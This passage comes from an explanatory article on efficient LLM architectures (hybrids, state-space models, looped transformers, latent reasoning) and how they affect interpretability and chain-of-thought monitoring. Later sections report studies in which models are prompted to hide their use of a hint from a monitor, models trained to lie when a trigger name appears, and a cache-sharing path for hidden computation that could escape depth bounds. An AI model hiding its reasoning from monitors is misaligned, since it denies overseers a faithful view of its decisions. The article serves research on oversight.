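*Sliding-window attention* lets each token read only the most recent tokens, such as the last 128. Older information can still arrive indirectly, because a token inside the window may have picked it up in the layer below. But each layer extends the reach by only one window, so in a model with 80 such layers, information can travel at most about 10,000 tokens.

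*Sparse attention* reads only the earlier tokens that seem relevant. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a version in which a small scoring network groups the earlier tokens into short blocks, averages the keys in each block, and compares the new token with these averages. The main attention step reads only the tokens in the best-scoring blocks. With a million tokens of text, this makes the attention step 7.6 times faster in prefill and 4.9 times faster in decoding. As *Millie 2* (2026) explains, the server still stores the keys and values of every block, since a later token may need them.

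### A memory of fixed size

A *state-space model* has no KV cache. Each layer keeps a *state*, a block of numbers whose size never changes, and updates it at every token:

*h_t = A_t · h_(t−1) + B_t · x_t*

*y_t = C_t · h_t*

Here *x_t* is the layer's input for token *t*, *h_t* is the state and *y_t* is the output. *A_t* sets how much of the old state remains, *B_t* sets what the layer writes to the state, and *C_t* sets what it reads from it. If *A_t* were always 0.99, a fact from 100 tokens ago would keep 37 percent of its strength, and one from 1,000 tokens ago would keep almost none. In Mamba, the best-known design of this kind, all three factors depend on the current token, so the layer can keep a name in its state and let filler words fade.

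*Linear attention* arrives at nearly the same formula from the other side. Ordinary attention weights each earlier token *s* by the exponential of *q·k_s*, so it needs all the old keys again for every new query *q*. *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) explains what changes with a simpler measure of similarity. If the weight is just *q·k_s*, and one leaves out a normalizing factor, the output becomes

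sum of (*q·k_s*) *v_s* = *q* · (sum of *k_s v_s*)

The sum in brackets is the same for every query, so the layer can store it, add a term for each new token and discard the individual keys and values.

Plain linear attention only ever adds. If a program sets *x* to 5 and later to 7, a lookup of *x* returns 12. *Gated DeltaNet*, the version in recent Qwen models, first looks up what the state already holds under the key and writes only the difference:

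*e_t = v_t* − (value that the faded state returns for *k_t*)

*S_t = α_t · S_(t−1) + β_t · k_t e_t*

*S_t* is the state. *α_t* controls fading and *β_t* controls the strength of the correction, and both are between 0 and 1. With both at 1, the lookup returns 7.

To compare memory, take the 80-layer model from the first section, whose cache grows by 0.33 megabytes per token. Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, keeps one matrix of 128 × 128 numbers per head in place of a cache, according to codepointer, in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. Assuming 64 such heads per layer and 16-bit numbers, one user needs:

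| | 1,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full attention in every layer | 0.33 GB | 33 GB | 328 GB |
| Hybrid, attention in one layer of four | 0.21 GB | 8.3 GB | 82 GB |
| Hybrid, attention in one layer of eight | 0.19 GB | 4.2 GB | 41 GB |
| Pure state-space model | 0.17 GB | 0.17 GB | 0.17 GB |

In the earlier example with 64 users and 100,000 tokens each, the hybrid with one attention layer in eight cuts memory traffic from about 34 gigabytes per token to 5.3.

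A fixed-size state also has drawbacks. In this example, one layer's state is as large as its cache for 512 tokens, so it saves no memory on texts shorter than that. It also makes earlier computation harder to reuse. When two requests begin with the same text, a server with an ordinary cache can reuse the stored keys and values up to the point where the texts diverge. A recurrent layer needs its state at exactly that point, and storing a state after every few tokens would take too much space. Handling this for K3 required a redesign of the cache in the serving software vLLM (2026). Agents depend on this reuse because most of their input is text the server has already processed. Kimi says in its K3 announcement that the reuse and the recurrent layers together let it offer the model at a competitive price.

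### Why fixed memories lose details

A state-space layer has to compress the text before the question arrives. Suppose a layer's keys have only two numbers, its values have one, and it uses the DeltaNet rule with no fading:

| Written so far | Lookup of (1, 0) | Lookup of (0, 1) | Lookup of (0.6, 0.8) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 under (1, 0) | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| then 3 under (0, 1) | 5 | 3 | 5.4 |
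| then 10 under (0.6, 0.8) | 7.8 | 6.7 | 10 |

The model retrieves the third entry correctly, but the other two are now corrupted because the third key overlaps with theirs. A head whose keys have 128 numbers can hold at most 128 separate entries without this interference. An agent copying an error code from 80,000 tokens ago needs the exact characters, so an average of several codes is useless.

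In *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*, Steifer (2026) proves a lower bound on the size of a layer's state that holds however the layer updates it. A model reads *n* bits and then the position of one of them. It must report whether that bit differs from the parity of the whole string, which is 1 if the string has an odd number of ones. Because the position comes last, the state must already hold enough information to answer for any of the *n* positions. At least 2^(*n*−1) strings call for different sets of answers, so they need different states, and the state must hold at least *n* − 1 bits. If the state is smaller, reasoning written after the position is given can't recover the missing information.

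Real models are far from this limit. The state in the memory table has about 1.3 billion bits, while 100,000 tokens carry at most 1.7 million. Interference between entries causes problems long before the state runs out of bits.

### Mixing the two

Hybrid models use a few attention layers to restore exact lookup and recurrent layers elsewhere to keep most of the saving. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that one attention layer in four worked best for Qwen3.5. One in two wasted memory on the cache, and one in eight lost recall. The survey *KV Cache Optimization Strategies for Scalable and Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) gives the same ratio for Kimi Linear, an earlier Moonshot model.

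Hybrids don't seem to perform worse as a result. The Qwen Team trained three versions of a model with 25 billion weights on the same amount of text. The version with full attention averaged 49.9 percent on nine benchmarks, a hybrid with sliding windows 51.2, and a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet 53.8. The team cautions that the comparison doesn't isolate which component caused each gain. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a model with 7 billion weights that closely resembles the earlier Olmo 3, except that Gated DeltaNet replaces its sliding-window layers. The hybrid needed 49 percent fewer training tokens to reach the same score on the MMLU exam questions and improved by 14.1 percent on a test of long texts.

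Several large open models now use such designs. Alibaba has used the Gated DeltaNet hybrid from Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8, according to LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), which calls that model an early preview of Qwen4. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, uses full attention in every fourth layer. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a family built mainly from Mamba-2 and expert layers, with only a few attention layers.

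The developers report large gains in *throughput*, the number of tokens a chip produces per second across all users. Nvidia gives its figures in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). Zhang, Lin and colleagues give the figure for Kimi Linear in *Kimi Linear* (2025).

| Hybrid | Weights (active) | Throughput gain | Compared with |
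| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 30 billion (3) | 3.3× | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 120 billion (12) | up to 2.2× | gpt-oss-120b |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion (55) | 5× | other leading open models |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 120 billion (12) | 2.34× and 1.90× | Qwen3.5 122B-A10B and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
| Kimi Linear | 48 billion (3) | up to 6×, at 1 million tokens | multi-head latent attention |

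Only the last row comes close to isolating the effect of recurrent layers, because Zhang and colleagues used the same training recipe for both designs. *Exact Linear Attention* (2026) reports underlying times of 1.84 milliseconds per token for Kimi Linear and 11.48 for latent attention. The Nemotron models also differ from the models they are compared with in their experts, number formats and serving software. The two Qwen models in the fourth row are hybrids themselves, so that gain must come largely from other differences.

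### What an inspector can still see

Each head in an attention layer gives the earlier tokens weights that add up to 1, so a researcher can see which tokens the head drew on. If a model approves a payment and one head put 90 percent of its weight on the sentence "the manager has signed", that is a useful lead, though it doesn't prove that the sentence caused the approval. A recurrent layer instead reads a state in which all the earlier tokens are already mixed together, so it never computes a separate weight for each one.

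A researcher can partly reconstruct the list. Writing out the state-space formula over many tokens shows that token *s* contributes to the output at token *t* through

*C_t · A_t · A_(t−1) · … · A_(s+1) · B_s · x_s*

Together, the factors in front of *x_s* act as an implicit attention weight, which Ali and colleagues worked out for Mamba in 2024. Unlike standard attention weights, these weights can be negative and need not add up to 1, so contributions from different tokens may cancel, and the weights are harder to read as a ranking of sources.

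Hybrids still have attention weights in some layers, but these explain less than they seem to. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) traced how hybrids look something up. A recurrent layer held the target of the search in its state and built the representation that a later attention layer used to form its query. The attention weights therefore show which token the model found, but explaining why it looked for that token requires examining the recurrent layers. The researchers found the same pattern with Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2. In larger models, several recurrent layers performed this role together, which makes the process harder to trace.

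Recurrent layers give an inspector a compact object to study, though being compact doesn't make it readable. Everything a recurrent layer carries forward from earlier tokens is in its state (and, in many designs, a small buffer of the last few tokens). In the example with 100,000 tokens, a snapshot of all the states in a pure state-space model takes 0.17 gigabytes, compared with 33 gigabytes for the full cache.

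### How well the tools carry over

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three standard tools on Mamba and RWKV, another recurrent design, using models with up to 7 billion weights. The first was *steering*, which adds a fixed list of numbers to a model's activations to change its behavior. To compute the list, they took pairs of prompts, one showing the behavior and one not, and subtracted the average activations for the second kind from the average for the first. Steering changed the probability of a behavior by at most 0.15 in Mamba and at most 0.2 in a transformer trained on the same text. For some behaviors, such as flattery, it had little effect in either model.

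Researchers could also steer the state directly. In one example, they took the difference between RWKV's states for "Use French" and "Write in English" and added half of it once, just before the reply. RWKV then wrote a story about dogs in French. Ordinary steering changes the activations at every token, but a change to the state persists, so it can be made once. Steering both the activations and the state worked only slightly better than steering either alone.

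The second tool was the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output step to a middle layer to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. It worked poorly in Mamba's early layers. Mamba uses the same matrix to encode tokens and to predict them, so the lens mostly returned the input tokens. A *tuned lens*, which learns a small correction for each layer, gave better predictions at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth, as in transformers.

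The third test is closest to what a safety monitor needs. Paulo and colleagues trained models to answer falsely whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They fitted probes on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt, which the models answered truthfully, then tested whether the probes could find the right answers to hard questions with "Bob". Logistic regression, the kind of probe described earlier, reached an average AUC of 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on the comparable transformer. A detector for unusual activations did slightly worse on Mamba (0.76 to 0.82, depending on the probes it used) than on the transformer (0.81 to 0.85). All these probes read the activations between layers, which recurrent models also have. Paulo and colleagues left probing the state itself to future work.

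Sparse autoencoders find similar features in Mamba models and transformers. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) trained autoencoders on every layer of a small Mamba and a small transformer, Pythia, and searched for the Mamba feature that best matched each Pythia feature. The average correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.76 between two Pythia models with different random starting points and 0.81 between two autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the correlation only slightly more than changing the random starting point did. The closest matches were mostly simple features, such as punctuation marks or parts of words. Complex features, which matter more for detecting something like deception, usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8.

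Wang and colleagues also traced the *induction circuit*, which continues a repeated pattern. After "Ada Lovelace" has appeared once, the circuit helps the model predict "Lovelace" the next time it reads "Ada". Mamba used essentially the same algorithm as a transformer, mainly through the state of layer 17 out of 24. But it wrote the pair "Ada Lovelace" into the state one token late, at the word after "Lovelace". A researcher who applied a transformer method unchanged would check the state at "Lovelace" and not find the pair there.

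These results make it likely that probes and autoencoders will work on hybrids once someone refits them. However, neither transfer study tested a model with both recurrent and attention layers, and both used models with at most 7 billion weights, while the largest deployed hybrid has 2.8 trillion.

### Is the hidden state a form of hidden reasoning?

A state-space model carries numbers from one token to the next without writing them down, and so does a transformer, through its KV cache. Carrying these numbers forward is therefore not enough to count as latent reasoning, in which a model keeps its intermediate steps in the activations. How well a model can be monitored depends on how many dependent steps it can take before it has to write something.

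Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned this into a measure. *Opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest chain of operations between two points that people can read, such as written tokens. To keep wasteful programming from inflating the number, they count the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. For *L* layers, *T* tokens and activations of length *D*, the depth grows at most in proportion to

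transformer: *L* · (log *T* + log *D*)

recurrent network: (*L* + *T*) · log *D*

With 80 layers and 100,000 tokens, a hidden path in a recurrent network could pass through 100,080 blocks, compared with 80 in a transformer. Taken at face value, this would make state-space models very hard to monitor. But the second formula is an upper limit for recurrent networks in general, including those that transform the old state in complicated ways at every token. Mamba and Gated DeltaNet compute *A_t* and *B_t x_t* without consulting the state, so two updates in a row merge into one of the same form:

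*h_2 = A_2 (A_1 h_0 + B_1 x_1) + B_2 x_2 = (A_2 A_1) h_0 + (A_2 B_1 x_1 + B_2 x_2)*

A chip can merge neighbouring tokens into pairs, pairs into groups of four, and so on, which takes only 17 rounds for 100,000 tokens. Developers use the same method to train these models in parallel. Under the shallowest-circuit rule, the text length therefore adds only a logarithmic term per layer, much as it does for attention, although each round is deeper for Gated DeltaNet because it merges whole matrices. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) reaches a matching result with a different argument, proving that Mamba and similar models have nearly the same limits as transformers. For example, they can't reliably follow a chess game in certain notations, even though a state seems to be meant for tracking a changing position.

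State-space models, like transformers, pass internal results only to the same layer or higher ones. The state of layer 40 passes to layer 40 at the next token and from there to the layers above, but not back to layer 10. The argument by Korbak and colleagues that long calculations must pass through written text still applies. It does not apply to latent-reasoning designs, which feed results from late layers back into early ones.

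Hybrid models can do some bookkeeping in their internal state instead of in text. In Steifer's task, a pure attention model with a fixed number of layers can't compute the parity without writing a scratchpad that grows as a power of the input length. A hybrid with one Gated DeltaNet layer and two attention layers needs no scratchpad, because it keeps the parity in its state and looks up the requested bit with attention. *Olmo Hybrid* proves a similar advantage for problems related to evaluating code. A monitor reading a hybrid's reasoning might therefore see fewer notes about facts the model is tracking, such as whether a user is currently logged in. These results are theorems about artificial tasks, and they don't measure how much less a Qwen or Kimi model writes in practice.

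In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter rule for which points count as readable. The model must have learned its tokens from material people can understand, and the developer must not have added new outputs or turned the tokens into a code for something else. Hybrids that write ordinary text meet this rule. Across open models, they found that opaque serial depth mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly.

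Hidden memory is a more serious problem if it is kept after the text that produced it is gone, because an investigator can no longer rebuild it by running the model on that text again. If a developer saved only this memory between sessions, the model could build on earlier hidden results indefinitely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the depth of a system with persistent, unreadable memory as unbounded.

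## Latent reasoning and looped transformers

Hybrid models add little *latent reasoning*, in which intermediate steps stay in the activations and never become text. Developers of other designs add it deliberately, hoping to get the benefit of a long chain of thought without generating every token of it, or to get better results from the same weights.

### Where the hidden steps take place

Every transformer does some latent reasoning while a token passes through its layers. For example, a model can name the sol as the currency used in Lima without writing "Peru". In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how many steps models can reason through this way. In their puzzle, several chains of equal length start from the same point. The model sees all the links and the last node of one chain, and has to name the first node after the starting point on that chain. The chains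 look alike, so the model must trace the links one by one. Without written reasoning, a tiny transformer learned to solve chains of three steps, and a fine-tuned GPT-4o learned to solve chains of five. GPT-5.4 solved chains of seven after seeing examples in its prompt. When models could write out the path, they learned to solve 20-step chains within 20 training updates.

The main difficulty seems to be learning the method. Models trained on five-step chains could also solve some eight-step chains, but models trained directly on six-step chains never did better than guessing. In earlier work that Xu and colleagues cite, small transformers reached at least 15 steps because their training mixed short and long chains.

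Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, went beyond the single pass. Their design, Coconut, can feed the last layer's activations, *h*, straight back into the first layer instead of turning them into a token:

written step: next input = the vector for a token chosen from *h*

continuous thought: next input = *h*

After some number of continuous thoughts, the model returns to writing text. A token carries about 17 bits, while *Computational depth is all you need* (Vegesna and Dahal, 2026) estimates that *h* holds about 100,000. One continuous thought can therefore represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a written sentence usually commits the model to one. Coconut did better than written reasoning on some logic problems that need a lot of search.

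*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a related method, CODI, which teaches continuous thoughts by imitation. A teacher writes out its reasoning and a student doesn't, and training pushes the student's activations towards the teacher's at certain points. The largest model in that study had 4 billion weights. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* notes that feeding continuous thoughts back into a model is hard to scale up because it makes training less parallel. A developer can normally train on all the tokens of a text at once, since the text supplies every input in advance, but the model has to compute continuous thoughts one after another.

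A *looped transformer*, also called a recurrent-depth model, passes each token through the same layers several times before producing any output. If *M* stands for the shared layers and *x* for the input, four passes compute *M(M(M(M(x))))*. The idea dates to the Universal Transformer of 2018, according to Raschka, who writes about language-model design. It drew wide attention in September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses it. OpenAI has not confirmed the report.

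The best-known open examples are Huginn, from *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025), and ByteDance's Ouro, from *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026, has the simplest loop. Ouro and Nanbeige repeat all their layers. Huginn repeats only its middle four layers and feeds the output of the first two into each pass, so every pass has access to the original input.

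| Model | Weights | Different layers | Passes | Layers each token goes through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 3 billion | 22 | 2 | 44 |
| Ouro-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 24 | 4 | 96 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 2.6 billion | 48 | 4 | 192 |
| Huginn | 3.5 billion | 8, of which 4 loop | 32 on average in training | 132 |

Looped models can still write a chain of thought. Looping adds hidden steps to every written token, while Coconut replaces written steps with hidden ones. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) points out that loops, unlike continuous thoughts and written tokens, don't take up space in the context.

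### What a loop costs

Looping reduces the number of weights a server has to store, but not the work per token. The table compares the 80-layer model from the first section, which has 70 billion weights at one byte each, with a model that has 40 of those layers and runs them once or twice.

| | 40 layers, one pass | 40 layers, two passes | 80 different layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights stored | 35 GB | 35 GB | 70 GB |
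| Operations per token | 70 billion | 140 billion | 140 billion |
| Weights read per decoding step | 35 GB | 70 GB | 70 GB |
| KV cache per token of text | 0.16 MB | 0.33 MB | 0.33 MB |
| Memory left for caches on an H100 | 45 GB | 45 GB | 10 GB |

The second pass has to read the weights again because a GPU can keep only tens of megabytes next to its arithmetic units. It also needs its own keys and values, since the activations that enter a layer on the second pass differ from those on the first. Raschka reports that the developers of Nanbeige tried sharing one cache between the two passes. This halved the cache size but made the model worse, so they released the version with separate caches.

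The last row shows the benefit. If each user has 1,000 tokens, one chip has room for 137 users with the looped model and 30 with the 80-layer model. Serving more users makes each decoding step slower (34 milliseconds instead of 24), but each token costs about a third as much. Most of this advantage disappears with more chips, since four H100s leave 285 gigabytes for caches with the looped model and 250 with the 80-layer model.

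This saving also matters only if the looped model is good enough to replace the 80-layer one. Running the looped model takes twice as much compute as a single pass through its 40 layers. *SMELT* (2026) summarises results from Schwethelm and colleagues, who estimated that in dense models, *r* passes through a layer are worth about *r*^0.46 different layers. Two passes are then worth about 1.4 layers and four passes about 1.9, so a developer who has enough memory does better with different layers.

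The results are different for mixtures of experts. In one of its model pairs, *SMELT* repeats the middle 6 of 12 layers. To offset the computation of the second pass, it shortens each token's list of activations from 1,280 numbers to 1,056, and to recover the lost weights it raises the number of experts per layer from 192 to 288. It also adjusts the attention heads to keep the cache about the same size. With arithmetic, total weights and cache all closely matched, the looped models needed 6.8 to 18 percent less training compute to reach the same loss. A provider would get a slightly better model for the same serving cost, or could train a somewhat smaller one.

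Ouro looks cheaper than it is. Zhu and colleagues report that the version with 2.6 billion weights matches ordinary models with 8 billion on many benchmarks. It beat the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 base model on the mathematics test MATH500, for example (90.9 to 62.3), but lost on the exam questions of MMLU (74.6 to 76.6). However, four passes through 2.6 billion weights take about a third more arithmetic per token than one pass through 8 billion. Ouro also has no sharing of keys and values between heads, so at 16 bits its cache takes

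2 × 192 layers × 2,048 numbers × 2 bytes = 1.57 megabytes per token

This is almost five times as much as for the 70-billion-weight model in the table. After 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the cache fills 16 gigabytes, three times as much as the weights. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) makes the same point about looped models in general: every pass adds its full running time to the wait and another set of keys and values to the cache, which can rule out running these models on the small devices that would benefit most from fewer weights.

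Ouro can skip passes. After each pass, a small *exit gate* estimates the probability that the model should stop there. If the gate gives 0.1 after the first pass and 0.5 after the second, the cumulative probability of having stopped is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. With a threshold of 0.5, the model would answer after two passes instead of four. But the code released on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, runs all four passes before it picks one, according to Raschka, and vLLM, a common program for serving models, doesn't support the gate.

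Looping could still pay for itself by shortening the chain of thought. With *T* passes, each written token costs about *T* times as much as with one, so an answer gets cheaper only if it needs fewer than 1/*T* as many tokens. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, ran Ouro with four and with eight passes, and recorded the length of its output on eight tasks. When told to conceal a hint, the larger Ouro model wrote 3,489 tokens on average with four passes and 3,459 with eight. The smaller one wrote 3,745 and 4,177. Doubling the passes roughly doubled the cost per token and saved almost no text. (Ouro did most of its training with four passes, so a model trained for eight might use them better.)

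A continuous thought takes about as much compute as a written token, because each requires a full pass through the model. Latent reasoning saves compute by using fewer continuous thoughts than written reasoning would use tokens, usually with some loss of accuracy. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared versions of a Llama model with about a billion weights on school mathematics problems. The model solved 61.9 percent with written reasoning, 55.5 percent with CODI, which uses continuous thoughts, and 25.5 percent with no reasoning.

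Press reports tend to equate fewer tokens with lower cost. TechTalks' *Why LLMs should stop thinking out loud (and what comes after chain-of-thought)* cites RecursiveMAS, a system in which several agents exchange activations instead of text. It used 75.6 percent fewer tokens and ran 2.4 times as fast. If running time were proportional to the number of tokens, it would have run 4.1 times as fast. Hidden steps and other work not included in the token count probably explain the gap. The article also says that HRM-Text, a latent-reasoning model with a billion weights, cost about $1,500 to train, but that figure doesn't show how much it costs to serve. Vegesna and Dahal, also writing about training, report that their deeper networks are 1.6 times as efficient as standard ones at 10^20 operations, and project a factor of 3.1 for training runs a million times larger.

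### How many steps before the model must write

An ordinary transformer can take only as many dependent steps between written tokens as it has layers. Looping the layers multiplies this limit by the number of passes, and continuous thoughts multiply it by the number of thoughts, which a developer can increase without changing the model.

Sheffield and colleagues give a rough formula for the opaque serial depth of a standard transformer, in which both logarithms are rounded up:

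layers × (4 · log₂ *D* + log₂ *T* + 17)

*D* is the number of activations per token and *T* is the length of the text. For a model with Ouro-2.6B's layers and a text of 65,536 tokens, each layer contributes 44 + 16 + 17 = 77.

| Use of the 48 layers | Layers in a row without text | Opaque serial depth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One pass | 48 | about 3,700 |
| Loop with 4 passes | 192 | about 14,800 |
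| Loop with 8 passes | 384 | about 29,600 |
| 1,000 continuous thoughts | 48,000 | about 3.7 million |

No open model that reasons in ordinary text exceeds 17,000 by this measure. A looped model with few passes can stay within that range, and two passes through 60 layers are about as deep as one pass through 120.

The limit on hidden computation in looped models depends on how they store their caches. With a separate cache for each pass, the second pass reads only what earlier tokens produced in their own second pass. Information can then move to the same pass or a later one, but never back to an earlier pass without going through text. The forum post *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes what happens when a developer saves memory by reusing cache space, which the Huginn paper offers as an option. Suppose a model makes ten passes but has space for only five.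 The sixth pass overwrites the entries of the first. When the next token makes its first pass, it reads results from the previous token's sixth, so information moves back five passes without appearing in the text. This can happen at every token, so over 1,000 tokens a hidden calculation could run through thousands of passes, even if the visible text is filler.

A model can write ordinary text and still have such a path. Raschka describes the *full-bandwidth transformer*, which writes normal tokens but also mixes the last layer's activations into the next input. In a test on a model with a billion weights, this feedback shortened the written reasoning on mathematics problems, but the effect disappeared after the model was trained to follow instructions. As in Coconut, the serial depth grows with every token, even though a reader sees a complete text.

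Researchers disagree about how much a fixed limit helps. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* raises the worry that a company could train a model to handle many passes, serve it with few, and increase the number when competitors catch up. Huginn shows that this is possible, since its training used a random number of passes and whoever runs it can choose 8, 32 or 64. The researcher Geoffrey Irving objects to relying on such limits at all. Experts in circuit complexity told him that a limit gives real assurance only if it is very low, far below the hundreds.

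There are two reasons to think that large numbers of passes aren't imminent. Models so far use much less depth than they have, as the seven steps of GPT-5.4 suggest (though the puzzle tests only one kind of reasoning). More passes also bring diminishing returns. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) looped a four-layer model up to 12 times and found that its accuracy followed

accuracy = α · log(depth) + β

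With this formula, going from 16 to 32 passes improves accuracy only as much as going from one to two, but adds 16 times as much computation. The larger looped models have used few passes. Zhu and colleagues cut the number of passes in Ouro from eight to four because training had become unstable. *SMELT* found two passes better than three or four, and it cites a team that also arrived at two with models of up to 20 billion weights.

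### Does looping make a model harder to monitor?

Wang and colleagues tested this directly by changing the number of passes in the same Ouro model. In five of their eight tasks, the prompt includes the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three, it includes a condition that the model should take into account. A second model, Qwen3.8-27B, reads the chain of thought and judges whether it openly relies on this cue. Their score is a version of the intervention measure described earlier:

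score = min( share of correct answers attributed to the cue / share the cue must explain , 1 )

The share that the cue must explain is again calculated from how much more often the model is right with the cue than without it. Unlike the product of true positive and true negative rates, this score doesn't penalise false alarms, so a monitor that flagged every answer would score 100 percent.

The largest drops appeared when the prompt told the model to conceal its use of the cue. For Ouro-1.4B the scores were:

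| Task | Questions in the set | 4 passes | 8 passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic | 50 | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 192 | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 100 | 54.4% | 43.6% |

Scores on these three tasks also fell when the prompt warned the model that a monitor was watching. The other five tasks showed weaker or different trends. In two of them, on health and safety, the model also received the correct answer as a guess, but its score did not fall consistently. In the three tasks with an added condition, the chain of thought stayed about as easy to monitor, but monitoring the model's actions became much less effective.

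The declines don't seem to come from weaker performance or shorter text. Across 32 combinations of task, model and instruction, changes in the score did not correlate significantly with changes in the share of correct answers (−0.13) or in length (0.25). One logic puzzle involved matching five students with the chapters of a philosophy book. With four passes, the model's reasoning mentioned the user's guess 22 times and included a question about how to reach the answer without relying on it. With six passes, the model mentioned the guess six times and used it as a check. With eight, it gave the same answer without mentioning the guess.

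The experiment can't distinguish between at least two explanations for this result. The extra passes may let the model do more of its work without writing it out, or they may simply make it better at following the instruction to hide the cue, which would be a change in CoT controllability. The experiment also covers only one family of models, and the comparison uses only questions where the cue helped at all three depths, so the logic figures come from at most 50 questions.

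A second comparison found no general disadvantage for looped models. Wang and colleagues compared the looped model Nanbeige4.2-3B with six ordinary models of similar size, number of layers or effective depth. When the models were told to conceal the cue, Nanbeige averaged 78.8 percent over the eight tasks, and the others averaged between 66.2 and 79.3. Without that instruction, Nanbeige scored 81.4 percent, higher than all six. The models differ in training data and ability, which could hide an effect of looping. Nanbeige is also a mild case of looping, since its two passes through 22 layers make it no deeper than many ordinary models. Wang and colleagues also tested Huginn, but it seldom used the cue and didn't reliably follow the instructions to hide it.

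By contrast, a forum study by Kuhn, evhu and Westover, published on September 18, 2026, found deep recurrent models less robustly monitorable than ordinary chain-of-thought models in one setting. The results are compatible if the harm depends on how much hidden depth a model has and how it learns to use it, so that two passes do little harm and many passes do more. But nobody has tested this in a looped model of the size that companies serve. The two Ouro models and Nanbeige have at most about 3 billion weights, and the largest looped models in *SMELT* have 54 billion, of which 1.6 billion are active.

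### Reading the hidden steps back

When reasoning leaves no text, a monitor can use a probe on the activations or try to turn the hidden steps back into words. Ferreira and colleagues compared these options on versions of the same small Llama model. One version wrote its reasoning, one answered directly, and two used continuous thoughts, one with CODI and the other with SIM-CoT, which adds a decoder trained to reconstruct one written step from each continuous thought. The researchers trained all four versions to rely on hints. The monitor saw only the run with the hint and had to detect when the hint had changed the answer.

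The monitors were trained on one set of questions and tested on another. The table gives their AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The logit lens here applies the model's output step to each continuous thought, and a language model trained for the purpose then reads the resulting words.

| Model | What the monitor reads | New mathematics problems | New questions about social situations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
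| Written reasoning | Its text | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Written reasoning | Activations at the answer | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| CODI | Logit-lens text | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| CODI | Activations at the answer | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | Logit-lens text | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT | Text from its decoder | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| SIM-CoT | Activations at the answer | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| No reasoning | Activations at the answer | 0.90 | 0.88 |

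On mathematics, hidden reasoning made monitoring only slightly harder. Written reasoning helped there because it often contradicted the answer. When the hint had changed the answer, the last calculation gave a different number in 79 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent otherwise. The question-answering tasks lack this signal because a model can write a plausible case for almost any option. When the researchers forced a mismatch by swapping in unrelated reasoning, the text monitor's AUC on their original set of everyday questions rose from 0.68 to 0.82. Probes on the two latent models also transferred badly to new questions of this kind, losing 0.17 and 0.25, compared with 0.05 for the model that wrote its reasoning.

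Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access matter more than whether the reasoning is written. The last row of the table limits this conclusion because it shows that a model with no reasoning steps was among the easiest to monitor. A probe can therefore detect reliance on a hint without following any reasoning. The experiment didn't test the different problem of detecting a plan that a model builds over many hidden steps.

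The recovered text was often poor. On mathematics, it contained numbers from the actual calculation mixed with noise and repetition. On everyday questions, SIM-CoT's decoder produced the same uninformative phrase beginning with "People" for every thought, and the logit lens mostly gave unreadable fragments. The steps were no easier to monitor with a decoder trained to explain them than with the logit lens. Part of the difficulty may be that a continuous thought represents several possible next steps at once, in which case no single sentence could translate it fully.

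Other researchers have had partial success. Ferreira and colleagues cite Dilgren and Wiegreffe, who recovered some intermediate calculations from Coconut and CODI. They also cite Ramjee, whose probes detected misaligned reasoning in a Coconut-style model even when its output looked harmless. In Ramjee's study, the researchers had planted the misbehavior, so they knew what to look for.

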